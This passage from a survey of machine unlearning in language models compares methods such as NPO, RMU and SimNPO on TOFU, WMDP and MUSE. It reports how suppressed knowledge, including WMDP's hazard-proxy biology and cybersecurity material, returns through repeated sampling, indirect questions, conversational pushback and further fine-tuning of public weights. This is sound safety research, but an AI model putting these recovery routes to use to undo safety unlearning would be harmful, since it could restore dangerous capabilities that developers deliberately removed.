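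Forget quality also varied with the number of invented answers per question. It was 0.06 with one answer, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The uneven pattern suggests the exact scores are unreliable, though the main effect is clear. One drawback of AltPO is that it teaches the model false statements. Using several answers spreads the probability among them, so the model states each with less confidence.

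### The forgotten answer in other words

NPO can also change a model's wording without removing the knowledge. Li and colleagues give the example of an invented author who "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the answer's overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, so unlearning appeared successful by both measures.

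They attribute this to the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from one answer goes mostly to others that were already likely. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives a simple formula for a single token. If the other logits stay the same, removing a token with probability *p*_t raises the next most likely one from *p*_s to

*p*_s / (1 − *p*_t)

Suppose a model completes "Her father was a" with "physician" 90 percent of the time and "doctor" 8 percent. Removing "physician" and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises "doctor" to 0.08/0.10, or 80 percent, so the model still usually states the fact.

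The example about English is weak evidence by itself, because a retrained model might also answer that an author writes in English. To test whether the problem was general, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. A judge model rated the most likely ones closest in meaning to the original answers. NPO's answers were almost as close, and much closer than those of a retrained model. During training, both GA and NPO at first made the likely group more probable. GA later destroyed these answers along with everything else, whereas NPO preserved them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists the survival of these answers as a significant failure of NPO-based methods.

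Another experiment suggests that NPO steers a model towards particular replacement answers. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected the answers that two small Llama models gave after NPO. At each checkpoint saved during training, the NPO update would have made those final answers more likely. Some movement towards them is inevitable, because the final model must come to favour its own answers. Still, the consistency across checkpoints suggests that NPO pushes the model in a steady direction, even though its loss doesn't specify a target answer.

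Li and colleagues proposed two remedies that also suppress the answers the model would give instead. One spreads the suppression at each position over the forgotten token and the model's current top predictions. The other samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. With Llama-3.1-8B, this second method raised the combined score for forgetting and utility from NPO's 0.53 to 0.60 on the 5 percent task, but only from 0.63 to 0.64 on the 10 percent task. A model retrained without the forget set also makes confident guesses, so suppressing all of them could make the unlearned model less like the retrained model it is supposed to match.

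### NPO among the methods of 2025 and 2026

NPO's ranking depends heavily on what a benchmark measures. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, with 27 tuning trials each. Its privacy score measures how closely a model resembles the retrained one under attacks that try to detect whether particular data were in its training set. The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, and the last column leaves out privacy. RMU, a 2024 method, pushes the model's internal activity on forgotten text towards a random direction.

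| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| GA with a retain loss | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

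SimNPO ranks first overall but last among these methods when privacy is excluded from the score. The ranking without privacy puts the retrained model at the bottom, so it clearly rewards excessive forgetting. The tuning also rewarded excessive forgetting, because the researchers chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone. NPO might have scored better on privacy with settings that made it forget less.

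Li and colleagues used the same 1-billion-parameter model and the same four forgetting measures but found that NPO, not SimNPO, matched the retrained model on the 10 percent task. Their retrained model scored 0.58 for forgetting instead of 0.31, so the two sets of scores are probably not comparable.

The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on the biology questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse when the model had to write an answer. Averaged over both kinds of test, RMU and related methods offered the best balance between forgetting and general ability. SimNPO was the best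 of the methods derived from GA.

RMU's advantage does not hold for every model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared methods on the same biology questions, on which guessing would score 25 percent. One of the methods, ELM, trains the model to answer as it would if a prompt described it as a novice. Each cell gives accuracy on the biology questions, then on MMLU.

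| Method | Llama-3-8B (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.1 / 60.1 | 65.9 / 58.7 |
| NPO | 29.5 / 49.0 | 25.3 / 42.3 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 37.1 | 45.6 / 47.4 |
| RMU | 25.0 / 40.2 | 31.7 / 57.6 |
| ELM | 33.2 / 53.9 | 26.6 / 52.8 |

RMU kept far more general knowledge than NPO in Zephyr but less in Llama. ELM kept more than NPO in both models, and in Zephyr it removed almost as much dangerous knowledge.

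By 2026 NPO was a standard baseline rather than the leading method. *TULIP* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* compare their methods with NPO and SimNPO, and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses SimNPO as a baseline. Some newer methods keep NPO's loss and add to it. For example, *GONE* (2026) adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on closely related facts, so that unlearning a person's date of birth does not also make the model forget their profession.

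## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone

A model that stops giving an answer after unlearning may have lost the knowledge (removal) or may still store it without expressing it (suppression). The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further and may recover suppressed knowledge. Recent tests suggest that most current methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it, though some of these tests also count lucky guesses as evidence that the knowledge remains.

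### Telling removal from suppression

A wrong answer may mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it still has the knowledge but doesn't express it. To distinguish the two, researchers test whether the right answer returns when they ask many times, ask indirectly or train the model further. The fairest comparison is with a model retrained without the forgotten data and tested under the same conditions. If the unlearned model names a forgotten author's birthplace in 30 percent of attempts and the retrained model guesses it in 25 percent, only the 5-point difference is evidence that knowledge remains.

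Suppression is easier to prove than removal. If a test recovers answers from the unlearned model that the retrained model cannot give, the knowledge was still there, but if it recovers nothing, the test may have been too weak. A test can also be too strong. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes attacks that adjust the numerical representation of a prompt until the model produces a chosen text. These attacks can make a model produce facts that were not in its training data, so their success does not show that the facts were in the weights.

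Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimisation (NPO) as methods that aim to remove knowledge, but argue that GA and its variants suppress it in practice. Part of their evidence comes from the internal activity of models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. Questions about the forgotten authors formed a separate cluster, while questions about retained authors stayed close to questions about authors who were not in the training data. The models therefore still distinguished the forgotten authors from unfamiliar ones. But a model could do this without being able to answer the questions, so this finding alone does not show that the facts survived.

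### WMDP and RMU

Many tests of recovery use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Experts wrote its questions, some of which cover chemistry, to measure knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself. Ordinary models already know much of this material, whereas researchers must first teach models the material in TOFU. But there is usually no model retrained without the WMDP material to compare with, so researchers compare scores with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

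The creators of WMDP introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with the benchmark. The RMU loss is

*L* = E‖*h*(*x*_F) − *c***u**‖² + α · E‖*h*(*x*_R) − *h*_ref(*x*_R)‖²

where *h* is the activity in a chosen layer and *h*_ref is the same activity in the original model. The first term pushes the activity on forget text *x*_F towards a fixed random vector **u**, scaled by *c*. The second keeps the activity on retained text *x*_R close to its original value, and α sets its weight.

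In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues sorted twelve unlearning methods into three families. The first, which includes GA and NPO, pushes the model's outputs away from the original ones. The second, which includes RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity. The third trains the model to decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

They also showed that a low WMDP score can be misleading. On one question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose a wrong option after NPO and after RMU, which counts as successful unlearning, but it produced nonsense when it had to write an answer. A score near 25 percent may therefore mean that the model can no longer respond sensibly to such questions, which is different from not knowing the answers.

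### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Chatbots usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same question can get different answers. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of revealing an unlearned fact, 128 answers have a 72 percent chance of revealing it at least once.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this risk by scoring the most revealing of *k* answers:

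leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*_*k*)]

Each score *S* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully an answer reveals the fact. For TOFU, a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another scored each answer 1 if it implied the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers generated 200 answers to each question and averaged the highest score over all possible groups of *k* answers, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing a single group.

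The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as percentages. Gradient difference is GA with a retain loss, and BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other recent methods.

| Model or method | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained model | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 65.3 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
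| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget. The retrained model's scores support a milder conclusion. That model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62 percent of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing plausible genres and cities. NPO scored 12 points higher than the retrained model after 128 attempts and 4 points higher after one. Some knowledge therefore remained after NPO, but much less than its score of 74.5 percent after 128 attempts suggests. BLUR-NPO and LoUK scored lower than the retrained model at every number of attempts.

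The same problem affects the test on news articles. One question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route in Poland. The retrained model produced the right number, 669, within 64 attempts.

RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning and adds the revealing ones to the forget set. It scores 4.1 percent, far below the retrained model, so by that standard it forgets too much. It may still suit a developer who only wants to keep certain facts out of the model's answers.

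Leakage also depended heavily on the top-*p* setting, which restricts sampling to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.2, repeating a question revealed little more on TOFU, even when the other settings favoured variety. If the most likely token has a probability above 0.2, no other token can be sampled. A company that runs its own model can set *p* low, but it cannot control the settings of people who have downloaded the weights.

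### Reaching a fact indirectly

An unlearned model may fail on a direct question about a fact and still use that fact to answer a different question. It may, for example, no longer say where an author was born but still name the currency of the author's native country. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) automatically generated such multi-step questions from what a model knew before unlearning. They found that these questions, and questions that used another name for a person or thing, could recover supposedly forgotten facts.

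Their analysis of the network's activity suggests a reason. Direct questions usually follow a dominant route through the network, which unlearning tends to disrupt, while multi-step questions often use other routes that unlearning leaves intact. Training on a forget set of direct questions would naturally have this effect, since it creates no pressure to change the other routes.

An unlearned fact can also follow from other facts that nobody asked the model to forget. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) represented what a model still knew after unlearning as a network of related facts, each with the model's confidence in it. A judge model then tried to infer the unlearned fact from this network. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts against people's and concluded that current evaluations overestimate how well unlearning works. They reported that even related facts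 in which the model had low confidence could substantially weaken unlearning.

The two results support different conclusions. If a model uses a supposedly forgotten fact as a step in its reasoning, and could not have got the fact from elsewhere, the fact is still in the weights. If a judge infers the fact from other facts, the original may be gone, because a retrained model that learned the same related facts would allow the same inference. Wei and colleagues' test therefore shows that a secret can still be inferred, but not necessarily that unlearning failed to match retraining.

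### Correcting the model in conversation

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how two models respond when a user questions their first answer to WMDP's biology questions. In one condition, the user asked the model to reconsider without saying whether it was right. In another, the user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers removed that option from the choices. The last column covers only questions that the model first got wrong.

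| Model | First answer correct (%) | Correct after reconsidering (%) | Wrong answers corrected, first option removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, GA | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 62.8 | 55.3 | 51.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, GA | 24.9 | 28.9 | 62.2 |
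| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 24.7 | 25.1 | 59.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32.1 | 29.2 | 34.9 |

After GA and NPO, both models corrected far more of their wrong answers than guessing would produce. They also corrected a larger share than the original models did, but only because the original models' mistakes were on harder questions. Llama's improvement after a request to reconsider is especially clear evidence of suppression, since the request contained no information about the answer.

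The low first scores may partly reflect a bias towards one answer letter. Three of the unlearned models scored exactly 24.90 percent, which would happen if they chose the same letter for every question. Removing that letter would then show which of the remaining options the model ranked highest.

RMU held up much better. Pan and Wang suspect that it makes the model rigid instead of removing its knowledge, because Llama changed only 17.6 percent of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. But rigidity cannot explain why RMU was within four points of guessing in the last column, where the model had to choose a different option. RMU seems to have made the knowledge hard to reach through questions, although further training can bring much of it back.

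Earlier conversation on other subjects had a smaller effect. After a series of multiple-choice questions on sociology, Llama's accuracy with NPO rose from 25.3 to 31.8 percent.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantise models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory, and earlier research found that this can expose unlearned material again. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values within its group. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears.

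In Fan and colleagues' experiments on WMDP, however, 4-bit quantisation did not restore the knowledge. It had little effect on methods such as NPO. With RMU and the methods that train a model to decline to answer, accuracy on the biology questions fell further, but general ability fell by much more, so the apparent improvement in forgetting was a sign of a weaker model. Unlearning particular texts, such as the news articles and books in the MUSE benchmark, was generally less resistant to quantisation than unlearning a field of knowledge.

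### Training the model again

Further training is a more severe test, but a model trained on the forgotten facts themselves may just relearn them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided this problem in 2024 by dividing the forget set into two parts that share as little information as possible. They made the model unlearn both parts, then trained it on one and tested it on the other. The logic is the same as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment on spurious forgetting, where questions about some invented people restored access to facts about others.

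*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites recovery rates above 88 percent from Deeb and Roger's work and reports similar results with Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 57.6 to 28.7 percent. Training on the other part of the forget set raised it to 54.6 percent, reversing 90 percent of the loss.

Even fine-tuning on harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge, so a customer could undo unlearning by accident. Earlier researchers had concluded that text related to the unlearned topic restores the most. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The sets of related text were larger, so the model received more updates. The earlier researchers also measured recovery at only one point, although it rose and fell during training. When Yoon, Hong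 and colleagues equalised the number of updates and compared the highest recovery in each run, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For trivia about Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the characters.

That result is not conclusive, because the score measured word overlap with the original model's answers. A model could score higher by regaining fluency without recovering any facts. Yoon and colleagues' experiment on TOFU provides stronger evidence. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget ten invented authors, then tested whether it could give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. They counted only the exact name as correct, and a model would be unlikely to guess it.

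One set of training questions concerned the same authors but asked about other details, such as their occupations. The other asked for the names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences as

similarity = 1 − (number of character edits needed) / (length of the longer sentence)

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the authors whose names the model had forgotten restored nothing, even though those questions often contained the missing names. Training on questions about other authors' names restored the forgotten names within a few updates. These questions did not contain the forgotten names, so the information must have survived in the weights. They were also more similar to the test questions, with an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the first set.

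A likely explanation is that GA had mostly suppressed the form of the answer, such as "The author's full name is", and practice with that form restored it. The researchers therefore rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning. This reduced later recovery, made forgetting faster and lessened the damage to other abilities.

### Twelve methods compared

No family of methods did best on every test in Fan and colleagues' comparison. The table summarises the methods without special protection against recovery.

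| Test | Methods that push outputs away (gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO) | Methods that disrupt activity (RMU, RR) | Methods that train the model to decline (ELM, DPO, IDK+AP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on forgotten material | Generally most resistant | Less resistant | Less resistant |
| Training on unrelated tasks | Often less resistant than RMU | More resistant | DPO the best of the three |
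| 4-bit quantisation | Little change | General ability falls | General ability falls |
| Adversarial prompts | More resistant | Generally vulnerable | From almost no resistance (ELM) to almost full (IDK+AP) |

RR is a variant of RMU that turns the model's internal activations away from their original direction. IDK+AP trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions targeted for unlearning, and adds an answer preservation loss to protect its ordinary answers to retained questions.

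Training on samples of the forget set restored more unlearned knowledge than training on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics. Resistance to adversarial prompts correlated with resistance to training on forgotten material, so a developer might use one as a rough guide to the other. Resistance to adversarial prompts correlated less with resistance to unrelated fine-tuning.

The good results for NPO and similar methods do not prove that they remove knowledge more deeply. These methods also damage a model's ability to write answers, which the researchers suggest may be why adversarial prompts recover so little. Comparing methods at equal general ability, as well as equal initial forgetting, would be better.

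### Why small changes can undo unlearning

One explanation for the fragility of unlearning concerns the shape of the loss. Let *L* be the unlearning loss, which is low when the model withholds the forgotten material. If unlearning has brought a single weight to a minimum of *L*, a later change δ raises the loss by about

Δ*L* ≈ ½ · *a* · δ²

where *a* is the curvature. With a curvature of 100, a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. With a curvature of 1, the same change raises it by only 0.005. At a sharp minimum, where curvature is high, even training on an unrelated task can therefore move the weights far enough to bring the knowledge back.

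Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for a flatter minimum. Instead of the loss at the current weights θ, it minimises the highest loss within a small distance ρ:

min over θ of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of *L*(θ + δ)]

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that SAM made unlearning significantly more robust to further training and to adversarial prompts. Fan and colleagues likewise found that NPO benefited from both SAM and invariant risk minimisation, which aims for results that hold across different kinds of data. TAR, a version of RMU that prepares the model during unlearning for later tampering, was more robust than plain RMU, but models trained with it answered open-ended questions much less well. Another variant, which trains against disturbances to the model's internal activity, brought no consistent benefit, and its loss surface was much less smooth than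 TAR's.

Xiao and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains from SAM, often at some cost to general ability. Curvature can only be part of the explanation, because it matters in which direction later training moves the model. They split the internal activity on forget text into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. GA mostly changed the few dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, the share that training reverses is

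recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* · σ² · *T*)

where σ² is the variance along the component, *T* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 99 percent of the change in the larger component, it has reversed only about 4.5 percent of the change in the smaller one.

Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, which directs the changes towards the remaining components. An earlier method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), filters dominant components out of the gradient. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after training on the other part of the forget set. "Dates" are the years of twentieth-century events. MLP Breaking pushes the output of the feed-forward layers away from its original direction.

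| Method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) | Dates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 → 57.5 | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

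With both additions, accuracy after further training stayed within about seven points of guessing, and MMLU scores hardly changed. This is a large improvement on RMU, but most of it came from CIR, since MCU alone made little difference. MCU needs careful settings. On the biology questions, removing only two components left accuracy at 36.7 percent after further training, which was worse than CIR alone.

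These results show that unlearning can resist one demanding test, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone. The researchers ran their main tests with only one form of further training. Their formula implies that enough training would reverse every change, although they argue that updates to the minor components tend to cancel out in practice.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the material out of the pretraining data. This produces, in effect, the retrained model that unlearning is meant to imitate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

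The filtering had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, and about 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small language model then selected which of the flagged documents to drop. Both stages together used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. A stricter version dropped every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the total.

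The filtered models had little knowledge of biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. Their protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the topic. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo earlier protections that developers add after pretraining. This difference is strong evidence that those protections leave knowledge in the weights, since a model that lacks the knowledge takes far longer to acquire it.

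Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt or through a search tool. Adding a method similar to RMU helped against this, but no combination held up against further training and supplied information used together. The unfiltered model scored only about 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so the experiment does not show how well filtering works for much more capable models. Developers also have to decide what to leave out before training begins.

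*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied gradient difference, RMU or a third method to a teacher model, then distilled it by training a student with random initial weights to imitate its predictions. Knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but does not affect its predictions cannot reach the student. Distillation made the unlearning more robust.

The drawback is that the student needed about as many training steps as a new model, because it was distilled on the same data as in pretraining, with the same number of updates. Distillation is most attractive when nobody can identify all the documents to leave out, because the unlearned teacher's outputs determine what the student learns from each document. However, a teacher that still gives a forgotten answer some probability could pass it on to the student, so the results on repeated sampling are relevant here too.

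Filtering probably works better for specialised facts than for broad skills. Hacking, for example, depends heavily on programming and reasoning, which a model also learns from harmless text. A model trained without any material on cyberattacks might therefore still be fairly good at hacking.

### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". They would reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, so that the model becomes nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. Lowering the probability of an answer would be suppression, scrambling internal activity would be obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" would be refusal. By this standard, WMDP measures suppression of a capability, because it does not specify which training data to delete.

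They worry mainly that using the wrong name leads people to use the wrong test. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model might refuse to answer the original problems but still use the reasoning skill it gained from them. Testing it on those problems would suggest that the unlearning had worked, while comparing it on new problems with a model retrained without that data could reveal the remaining influence.

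One reply is that a model only has to stop giving certain answers. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model does not reproduce the material under expected conditions of use. They prefer suppression where it meets the practical need, though they want research on removal to continue. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often enough, but not where the data's influence must be removed or the model must withstand later changes.

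Others object that retraining a large model is too expensive to serve as a standard. Yoon and colleagues answer that researchers can use a substitute, such as an earlier checkpoint, if they say what it stands for. As a compromise, Yoon and colleagues also accept "unlearning" as a general term, with a qualifier that states what each method guarantees.

Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking who controls the model. A company that keeps the weights private can limit sampling, filter answers and prevent customers from fine-tuning, so suppression may meet its needs. Ren and colleagues suggest that legal erasure may require true removal, while output-level suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. But suppressing harmful knowledge is not enough when the weights are public, because the people who most want that knowledge can train the model further.

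## What unlearning damages besides its target

Unlearning can damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove, even when it leaves part of its target in the model. Suppose a developer wants to remove dangerous virology, such as ways to make a virus spread more easily, but keep ordinary biology. A model retrained without the dangerous documents might also be slightly less accurate on related subjects, because it was trained on less text about viruses, so only a loss larger than this counts as damage.

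The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text are the closest thing to models retrained without dangerous virology. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests, so lacking this knowledge doesn't by itself make a model worse at everything else.

### Why removal spreads

Texts on dangerous virology and texts on ordinary virology share facts and words. Both may explain how influenza infects cells and mention SARS-CoV-2, and the network's internal features for them overlap.

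Lowering a model's score for one text can also lower its score for other texts that share its features. Suppose a model has two weights, one for the feature "viruses" and one for "laboratory methods", and scores a text by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. A dangerous text has features (0.8, 0.6) and a textbook passage on viruses has (1, 0). The most direct way to lower the dangerous text's score by 1 is to change the weights by (−0.8, −0.6), which also lowers the textbook passage's score by 0.8.

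If the textbook passage is in the retain set, training can change the weights by (0, −1.67) instead. The dangerous text's score still falls by 1, and the textbook's stays the same. But protecting the textbook increases the damage to a harmless passage on flu testing, with features (0.6, 0.8), that is not in the retain set. The flu passage's score now falls by 1.33, compared with 0.96 before.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, distinguish two reasons why the damage spreads. Some of it is unavoidable, because a model could piece dangerous knowledge together from harmless facts. The rest is incidental, because unlearning one subject may also weaken another that often appears with it in the training text, even if neither depends on the other.

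### How far the damage reaches

To measure the spread, Rinberg and colleagues took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles most similar to each. For influenza B virus, the closest articles cover other flu viruses. Herd immunity and DNA sequencing come somewhere between 250th and 500th, and later articles are mostly unrelated. A language model wrote about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from these articles. The ripple effect at distance *x* is

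*R*(*x*) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after it)

over all topics at that distance.

All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct did the most damage on topics close to the target. Accuracy recovered smoothly on more distant topics with ELM, but stayed well below the original at every distance with gradient difference and TAR. A retrained model might show a milder form of ELM's pattern, but it should not do worse on subjects unrelated to viruses.

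The pattern for ELM was nearly the same in four model families, which suggests that it depends mainly on the method. The comparison for RMU covered only two families. The stopping point also mattered, because RMU's accuracy fell steadily during unlearning, whereas ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered.

The size of the losses is less certain, because the correct answer was B or C for 82 percent of the questions. A model would score 44 percent by always choosing C but only 10 percent by always choosing A. Since unlearning can give a model a preference for one letter, some of the differences between methods may reflect that preference.

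After unlearning, accuracy was much lower on WMDP questions than on questions about the closest Wikipedia topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than concepts. The evidence for this is weak because WMDP supplies separate documents for unlearning, so the models were presumably not trained on the questions. The WMDP questions may also be harder.

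### Knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, 2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They call such a question a knowledge hole if the forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it, so a model retrained without the forget set should still answer it well.

The search used two kinds of questions. A language model wrote the "adjacent" questions, which were harmless and built around keywords from the forget set. The "latent" questions came from a second model, trained with reinforcement learning to write valid questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer.

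RMU removed knowledge of dangerous biology from Zephyr-7B. The other methods removed 50 harmful answers, on subjects such as weapons and drugs, from Mistral-7B-Instruct. LLMU combines gradient ascent (GA), a retain loss and training on irrelevant answers.

| Method | Adjacent questions: mean score | Adjacent answers scoring 1 (%) | Latent answers scoring 1 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 0 → 45.7 | 0 → 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 |
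| GA + KL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 0 → 75.2 | 0.6 → 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO + retain loss | 7.3 → 3.7 | 0 → 31.7 | 1.0 → 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 0 → 38.5 | 0.3 → 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 |

After RMU, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, although its MMLU score had fallen by only about one point.

The latent figures show that many failures exist, but they don't measure how often users would meet them, because the researchers kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers. The adjacent figures are more representative of questions near the target, though they came from a small sample. For RMU, a filter left only 105 of the 1,000 candidate questions, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the large amount of ordinary science in the forget documents.

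*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images. Its test questions reuse harmless patterns from the forget set's answers, such as "fill A with B", in tasks on harmless subjects. The filtered questions share no facts with the forget set, so poor answers would suggest that the damage spread through shared wording.

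### Why a fixed retain set misses the damage

Training protects what is in the retain set, a sample chosen in advance. Ko and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set for GA, NPO and LLMU. TruthfulQA scores rose from 56.0 percent to between 57.5 and 60.7 percent, but answers to the adjacent questions became much worse. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can also miss damage to written answers, as Fan and colleagues found with NPO.

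The forget and retain sets may also contain the same facts, such as what the flu vaccine protects against. A retrained model would still learn these from the retain set, so a test should not require the unlearned model to forget them.

*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents LUCID, a system for finding such overlaps. It converts texts into simple facts, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts), and drops every fact from the forget set that also appears in the retain set. In the MUSE benchmark, this removed 31.7 percent of the facts from the news articles and 33.7 percent from the books.

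Leaving the shared facts in the test made unlearning look less successful. It raised the overlap between the unlearned models' answers and the correct ones from 19.7 to 26.1 percent, and a measure of agreement in meaning from 32.4 to 35.2 percent. A developer tuning a method to lower these scores would be rewarded for removing facts that the retrained model contains.

The true overlap could be larger or smaller than a third, because LUCID requires exact matches. It can miss a fact stated in different terms, and two identical entries can mean different things in context. Jiang and colleagues found that MUSE's original questions covered only 0.8 percent of the facts in the news articles and 7.1 percent of those in the books. LUCID generated about 181,000 questions to cover the rest.

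### Invented answers

After unlearning, a model may invent something in place of the forgotten fact. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because it could damage the heart. A model made up a description of the drug after RMU and repeated meaningless tokens after NPO.

The researchers also measured how often models declined to answer WMDP's biology questions or said they did not know. They then repeated each declined question to see whether the model would decline again.

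| Model | Declined once (%) | Declined both times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
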